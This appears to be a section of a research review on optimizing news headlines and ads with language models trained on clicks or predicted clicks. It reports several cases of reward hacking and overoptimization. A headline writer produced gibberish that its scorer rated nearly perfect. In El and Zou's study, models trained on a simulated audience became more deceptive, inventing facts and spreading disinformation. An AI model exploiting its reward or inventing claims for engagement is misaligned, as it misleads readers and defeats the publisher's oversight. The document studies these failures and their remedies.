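| Reinforcement learning | Model trained on live clicks | +2.57% | +0.87% |

Choosing headlines with live clicks made the biggest difference. Adding a bandit to do this raised the imitation writer's CTR by 2.9 percentage points, and replacing that writer with one trained by reinforcement learning on predicted clicks added another 0.9. Time spent also increased, which suggests that the new headlines didn't just attract clicks from people who left disappointed. Baidu didn't test the reinforcement-learning writer without live selection, so the results don't show whether its headlines alone could have beaten the originals.

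### Making news engaging without making it more polarizing

A news publisher may want more readers without becoming more partisan. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) studied this conflict in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*. They had GPT-4o mini rate 13,508 full New York Times articles from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically polarizing they were. Among articles on similar topics, one extra point of engagement went with 1.07 extra points of polarization. In human ratings of about 1,000 articles, the increase was 0.72 points.

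After GPT-4o mini rewrote articles to be more engaging, its average engagement rating for them rose from 7.68 to 8.99, and its average polarization rating rose from 5.53 to 5.89. The standard deviation of the new engagement ratings was only 0.11, so nearly every rewritten article got a 9. The ratings can show that the model rated its rewrites as more engaging than the originals, but they are almost no help in determining which rewrites were better.

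Cheng and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama-3-8B to rewrite articles with both aims in mind. They first fine-tuned it on original articles paired with more engaging versions. Next, they trained a reward model to score how well a text avoided polarization. In the last step, they used a form of DPO that adds this score to the usual comparison of more and less engaging texts. In effect, the writer maximizes

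*w · engagement + (1 − w) · low polarization*

where the publisher chooses *w*, a weight between 0 and 1.

They compared this writer with one trained with standard DPO only for engagement, on articles that neither had been trained on. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 3 and human raters judged the results. Both writers made the articles more engaging, but only the one trained solely for engagement also made them significantly more polarizing. The writer trained for both goals avoided this largely by changing features that affect polarization more than engagement, such as provocative language and the balance of perspectives. Putting more weight on low polarization made the articles less polarizing but also less engaging.

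The feedback in this study came from a prompted model. Human raters confirmed the results, but no one measured clicks or reading time. GPT-4o mini's engagement ratings correlated at 0.65 with people's ratings, which is fairly good agreement about what people call engaging, but the Upworthy results show that this can differ from what they click. The study was also about whole articles, which readers usually haven't seen when they decide whether to click.

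In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) use two guide models to steer a language model as it writes headlines, without retraining it. One guide steers it toward engaging wording, and the other steers it away from clickbait. An editor can adjust the strength of each guide to get anything from a neutral paraphrase to a livelier headline. Both guides were trained on real, neutral headlines and on clickbait versions written by a language model, so their measure of what attracts readers also comes from a model rather than from clicks.

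### Teaching the writer why headlines won

In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) use the Upworthy archive to train a model to write headlines, using explanations as well as test results. They reason that a model trained only on winning headlines may copy their surface features. In their experiments, standard direct preference optimization (DPO) did this, filling headlines with clickbait words. Their alternative adds a short list of hypotheses about why people engage with a headline, for example that it opens a curiosity gap or centers on a protagonist.

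Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, illustrates the method with two headlines for a story about the death penalty:

| Headline | Clicks | Impressions | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" | 19 | 3,017 | 0.63% |
| "The Fact That Sometimes Innocent People Are Executed Is Enough … But This?" | 26 | 2,974 | 0.87% |

As in Zhou and colleagues' earlier method, a language model suggests why the winning headline in each such pair won. It can produce a plausible reason for any result, including one due to luck. Sudhir attributes the 38% difference in this example to framing, but that is a difference of seven clicks, and two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least that much about 27% of the time.

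The method therefore needs to check the hypotheses on other data. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, a later account of the project, the researchers test how each hypothesis affects the quality of generated headlines across the training data, then search for the combination that works best. During DPO, they add the chosen hypotheses to the writer's input along with the story text, which they collected separately from the web. The hypotheses are meant to influence how the writer's behavior changes during training, while *β* limits how much it can change.

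The project used 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Human evaluators preferred the headlines from the hypothesis-guided writer in 38% of comparisons and those from standard DPO in 31.5%. If the remaining 30.5% were ties, evaluators chose the guided writer's headlines in about 55% of the comparisons where they had a clear preference. The guided headlines also contained less clickbait and hyperbole and had a more varied vocabulary, although the training didn't target these qualities directly. The advantage was largest when training data was scarce, which would matter to publishers with few past tests. The researchers also tried hypotheses from human experts and a direct penalty for clickbait, but neither improved every measure.

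This headline-writing model was trained on preferences from real clicks, but its evaluation relied on the Yale evaluators' judgments. Like the students Ye and colleagues surveyed, these evaluators may have preferred headlines that would not get more clicks. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since the method was partly meant to avoid clickbait, but a live test would be needed to show whether the guided headlines attract more readers.

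## Which prediction errors would optimization amplify?

If a publisher uses a predictor to guess the winner of a single test, a mistake loses that story some clicks. If the publisher uses the predictor's scores to choose among fifty drafts for every story, or to train the model that writes headlines, the same mistake can change every headline on the site. Optimization amplifies consistent errors, such as scoring every headline phrased as a question too high. Errors that vary randomly from draft to draft mostly just reduce the gain from optimizing.

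### Two gaps

A high-scoring headline may draw fewer clicks than predicted (a prediction gap), or it may draw as many as predicted but be one that readers resent or the publisher is ashamed of (a value gap).

Training on more clicks narrows only the gap between predicted and actual clicks. If a headline promises a secret that the story never reveals, readers find out only after clicking, so their disappointment doesn't lower the click count. A perfect click predictor would correctly predict those clicks and give the headline a high score.

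Advertising research shows how far clicks and quality can diverge. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes video ads at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. They trained one model to judge pairs of videos by the company's advertising experts' standards, which cover coherence, consistency with the product and clickbait, among other things. It agreed with human judges on 69.5% of pairs but picked the video with the higher click rate in only 53.3%, barely better than a coin flip. Part of this gap arose because the human set kept only pairs on which three annotators agreed, while the click results were noisy. But a second model, trained on clicks, got 60.85% of the same click pairs right, so the clicks contained information that the experts' standards missed.

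### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a predictor is right on 67% of random pairs, and its score for each draft is the draft's true appeal plus a random error. Under the normal distributions assumed earlier for best-of-*n* sampling, the highest-scoring of fifty drafts would appear to be 4.5 standard deviations of true appeal above the average draft, but would really be about 1.1 above. Three quarters of the apparent advantage comes from random error, but the publisher still gets a better headline than by picking at random. The errors are unrelated to wording, so they don't push the headlines towards any particular style.

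A systematic error does. Suppose 20% of the drafts are questions, and questions are neither better nor worse than other drafts. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point, but the predictor wrongly adds half a point to every question. The share of questions among the winning drafts then depends on how many drafts compete:

| Drafts per story | Questions among the winners |
|---|---|
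| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 50 | 42% |

The predictor is no worse in the last row than in the first. The publisher has only used it harder.

Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, ran a simulation that shows the same difference in a trained writer. A language model wrote headlines for sports stories, and the aim was to make them as positive in sentiment as possible. Loghmani then spoiled the reward in different ways before using it for reinforcement learning:

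| Reward used in training | Average sentiment | Headlines naming an East Coast team, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of existing headlines) | 0.476 | 613 |
| Sentiment | 0.917 | 430 |
| Sentiment plus random noise | 0.881 | 466 |
| Sentiment plus noise plus a bonus for popular teams | 0.727 | 1,190 |

Random noise eliminated about 8% of the possible gain in sentiment. With the team bonus added, the loss was 43%. The two losses aren't directly comparable because the bonus was larger than the typical noise. But only the bonus changed what the headlines were about. With it, the writer mentioned East Coast teams, which earned the largest bonus, more than twice as often.

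### A worked example with question headlines

Under the training objective from the previous section, with its penalty of strength *β* for leaving the original writer, the writer that does best gives headline *y* the probability

*π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)*

where *π₀* is the original writer and *r* is the predictor's score. If a feature adds *d* to the score and is independent of everything else that affects it, training multiplies the odds of that feature by

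*exp(d / β)*

Suppose again that 20% of the original drafts are questions (odds of 0.25), and that *β* is 0.1. Training on a predictor that wrongly gives questions a bonus of +0.1 multiplies those odds by *e*, or about 2.72, and raises the share of questions to about 40%. If the true value of a question is −0.2, training on the true values would instead multiply the odds by 0.14 and cut the share to about 3%.

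These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the reward that a real predictor would give a question during training, and the correlations in the earlier section on misjudged features don't convert directly into values of *d*. The formula also describes training that runs to its end point, which real training may not reach. It does show how the penalty and the error interact:

| Penalty *β* | Predictor gives +0.1 | Predictor gives −0.1 | Predictor gives the true −0.2 |
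|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 3% | 0.5% |

The middle column shows the milder mistake, where the predictor gets the direction of an effect right but underestimates its size. A writer optimized against such a predictor still improves, but more slowly. Opus 5.5 would probably make this mistake because it disfavors questions too weakly. The prompted Qwen model favors questions, so it would make the worse mistake of getting the direction wrong.

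When the predictor gets the sign of a feature's effect wrong, training on that feature lowers true appeal. At *β* = 0.1, questions lower the average headline's true appeal by 0.04 before training (20% of 0.2) and by 0.08 afterwards. Their contribution to the predicted score doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, so someone who watched only the score would see an improvement. Other features might still make the trained writer better overall, so a predictor with some errors of this kind can still be useful.

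Optimization can exaggerate a cue even when the model correctly predicts the direction of its effect. An effect measured on ordinary headlines may disappear or reverse when a writer pushes the cue further than any editor did. Aperstein and colleagues treat clickbait as an extreme form of the ordinary cues that make a headline engaging, not as a separate style. Similarly, according to Sudhir, a headline-writing model trained with standard DPO in Yale's experiments on Upworthy data overused its five most common words and stopped using rare ones. Those words may well have helped in the original tests, but that doesn't mean readers want them in every headline.

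### Headlines unlike the ones in the archive

A click-trained model's 87% accuracy was measured on pairs of headlines with a clear winner, all written by Upworthy's editors between 2013 and 2015. Optimization would apply the model to other headlines.

A language model would write some of the candidate headlines, and it can produce many that an editor would reject at once. The archive contains few headlines like these because Upworthy's staff discarded most of their drafts before testing. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) stress that a reward model must work on texts it has never seen, and contrast the assumptions this requires with the way researchers usually collect preference data. Jung and An's tests are somewhat reassuring, since their models lost at most about three points when judging a headline format that was missing from their training,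 but nobody had written those headlines to score well with the model.

The choices also get harder once a predictor has narrowed fifty drafts to its top five, because the remaining drafts have similar scores. Under the same simple model as before, a predictor that is right on 67% of random pairs would be right on only about 57% of pairs from its own top tenth. This may be one reason Nextdoor found no clear further gain when its reward model chose among several ChatGPT subject lines.

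Headlines written to score well are the hardest for a predictor to score accurately. The predictor gives the same headline the same score every time, so an error that looks random across a test set is fixed for any particular headline. A model being trained to write high-scoring headlines can find one that the predictor scores far too high and then produce more like it.

In an early example, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019, *Clickbait?*) trained a small neural network to score how sensational Chinese headlines were. Its positive examples were news headlines that had drawn many comments, and its negative examples were headlines from a summarization program. On 100 headlines that people had labeled, the scorer was right 65% of the time. They then used its score as the reward for training a headline-writing model. The scorer gave 0.99996 out of 1 to one of the resulting headlines, which reads in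 translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

The scorer had learned to separate popular headlines from dull ones, but it had seen no gibberish in training and so had not learned to score it low. Xu and colleagues responded by mixing the reward with imitation of human headlines. The writer mostly copied the style of the human headline when it was already sensational, and relied more on the reward when it was dull. Even then, the reward dominated and a few unnatural phrases came back, so they had to drop the dullest headlines from training. People judged 60.8% of the final headlines sensational.

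Today's language models start out far more fluent than earlier ones, and a penalty for moving away from their original writing makes them unlikely to produce nonsense. But the underlying problem, reward overoptimization, remains. Meta's ad-writing model got worse late in training while its scores kept rising.

No published study has optimized headlines against a predictor trained on Upworthy clicks and then tested the results on readers. The Yale project comes closest, but it did not use a separate predictor or measure clicks on the new headlines. It is therefore unknown how much this optimization would improve or worsen headlines. The best evidence comes from related problems.

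### When the clicks themselves mislead

A publisher that has never run A/B tests might train a predictor on its ordinary records of how many clicks each published headline got. These records contain another systematic error because outside causes, which statisticians call confounders, also affect clicks. For example, a headline about an election may do well because many people visited the site that week, but a model could attribute its clicks to the wording.

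Loghmani demonstrated the problem with answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people are visiting. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a model to write answers. When the model was trained only to imitate the existing answers, 13.7% of its own contained "Happy", close to the one in seven expected from the data. DPO, which trained it to prefer higher-scoring answers, raised this to 21.2% because the greeting was more common among those answers, even though it had no effect on any reader.

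Le, Nguyen and colleagues also find that DPO inherits bias from confounders such as topic and style (*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*).

Loghmani used the Upworthy archive to measure how useful such records are. Loghmani trained one model on complete tests and another on a single, randomly chosen package from each test with its click-through rate, as if Upworthy had never tested anything. Both models then ranked headlines from new tests. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of winners from losers, was 0.82 for the model trained on complete tests and 0.74 for the one trained on single packages. The second model still learned a good deal, and part of its shortfall must come from training on only about a quarter as many packages.

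The single-package model also learned which months had high click rates. Loghmani could reduce this with stronger regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. The penalty's strength is usually chosen by testing how well the model predicts click rates in other ordinary records. That method selected 18,000, but 50,000 ranked headlines best in real tests. The ordinary records contained the same monthly pattern, so a model that had learned it looked accurate on them. A publisher without any A/B tests could not detect this problem.

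Loghmani's remedy estimates the confounder's effect and subtracts it from the reward before training. In the sports simulation, this raised average sentiment from 0.727 to 0.842 and cut mentions of East Coast teams from 1,190 to 531. It also worked in a harder version where popular stories tended to be sad. The uncorrected reward there fell slightly as sentiment rose, so training on it had almost no effect (average sentiment 0.493), while training on the corrected reward reached 0.850. But Loghmani had built the confounder into the simulation and knew what to subtract, whereas a news site would first have to identify its confounders.

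Randomized tests avoid most of this. The exceptions are the months of faulty randomization and models trained on raw click rates.

### Training against a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the reward comes from simulated readers in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each item. GPT-4o mini then played 20 personas, and each persona commented on the messages and chose one.

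In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate whichever message most personas chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the personas' comments. The optimization was mild, with two candidates per item and one pass through 1,024 items. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained models equally:

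| Task and model | Win rate after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing that, according to the article, killed at least 78. After training, both models' campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric, and their posts encouraged unsafe behavior more often.

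The abstract's summary of these results is easy to misread. Its "6.3% increase in sales" is a 56.3% win rate among simulated customers, not a change in actual purchases. The abstract pairs this figure with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise comes from the other training method.

The increases in the table are also mostly small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. For Llama's posts, that number fell from about 80 to 57. El and Zou's margins of error reflect repeated checks of the same messages, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with new products or another training run. Still, across both training methods, 18 of 20 measurements moved in the harmful direction,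 which would be surprising if training had no effect.

It's less certain that the audience's preferences made the messages more misleading. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though the simulated customers hardly preferred them. Fine-tuning might make a model slightly less careful regardless of the training data. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations, but the main results compare only the untrained model with the two trained versions.

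Changing how the audience is described can also change the harms while leaving the gains similar. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas that had only demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The trained models won at least as often overall, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in social media posts rose sharply only for Qwen with text feedback.

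El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated figure. The study asked about intentions rather than recording purchases, but the result suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what people find persuasive.

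That makes the result more worrying for publishers, because it points to the value gap. A better simulation of the customers wouldn't have removed the invented mention of silicone, since the simulated audience judged the messages without checking them against the source. Click predictors that use only the headline, such as Jung and An's count-fitting model, have the same limitation, because they can't check a headline against the story.

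### Which remedies fix which errors?

Click training directly fixes a feature with the wrong sign. It largely corrected Qwen's mistake about question marks, and in the worked example it would replace the wrong +0.1 with about −0.2. It doesn't stop a model from exaggerating a real effect, as with headline length, and it doesn't affect whether headlines are accurate.

Another approach is to make the reward ignore features that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train reward models whose predictions stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, and report less bias from text length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This approach still requires someone to decide which features are irrelevant. In headlines, length and question marks seem to go with real differences in clicks, so removing them from the reward would discard useful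 information.

Fresh tests on readers are the best protection against errors that appear only in optimized text. ByteDance built its system around such tests. For each product, it showed users 12 generated videos at random, outside the normal ranking system, and used a video's result only after at least 1,000 impressions. The reward model was therefore trained on output from the same generator it would later score. In a live test, the version of the generator trained with these rewards had a click-through rate 2.72% higher than the version that only imitated examples, and 2.63% more of those clicks led to a conversion, such as a purchase. Bu and colleagues give no margins of error, but the result suggests that a reward model with 61% accuracy can be worth optimizing against when its training data is updated as the generator changes.

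A publisher could do this on a smaller scale by testing optimized headlines against ordinary drafts and pooling the results by feature. Persson and colleagues analyzed 417 Upworthy tests and estimated the effect of a question with a standard error about a fifth the size of the effect. At that precision, about 140 such tests would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A site that tests one story a day could run them in a few months, and the results could reveal that a predicted effect has the wrong sign before the error spreads through thousands of headlines. However, click tests can't detect false headlines that readers like.

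Limiting optimization reduces both gaps but also the benefit. In the worked example, a stronger penalty limits the rise in questions when the predictor wrongly favors them, but it also limits the fall when the predictor rightly disfavors them. El and Zou cite research on another kind of harmful fine-tuning in which this penalty reduced misbehavior but also somewhat reduced performance.

The KL penalty is also poorly suited to preventing falsehood, because it measures how far the writer's probabilities have moved, not how much the change matters. A rare fault can nearly triple in frequency with little penalty. Raising the share of questions from 20% to 40% adds at least 0.10 to the KL divergence, while raising the share of posts with disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, as happened with Qwen, adds only about 0.02.

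Addressing the value gap requires a measure of something other than clicks. The simplest approach is to instruct the model. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) describes a benchmark whose headline prompt asks for Upworthy's style, forbids invented facts and allows a headline to withhold a detail only if the omission doesn't mislead. El and Zou also instructed their models to be truthful, but training still made most of them less truthful. Comparing the finished headline with the story is a stronger check. Baidu found that its headlines drifted away from their articles without one.

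Bu and colleagues measured the trade-off between clicks and quality by changing the reward in the last stage of training. Two reward models, one for clicks and one for the experts' standards, compared each new version's videos with those of the version that only imitated examples:

| Reward | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
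| 60% clicks, 40% quality | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding quality to the reward lowered predicted clicks by half a point and raised quality by four points. But the same models supplied the rewards and graded the videos, so some of these wins may be overoptimization. The live test doesn't show whether they are, because it included only the combined version and measured only commercial results.

An accuracy or quality score can also be wrong in consistent ways, and a writer trained on it will exploit those errors too. El and Zou make a similar point about using their checks during training, since no set of checks covers every kind of harm. Measures of what readers do after the click, such as time spent on the story or return visits, are harder to inflate with a headline alone. But they arrive later, and because they also depend on the story, a publisher would need more readers to learn anything from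 them.
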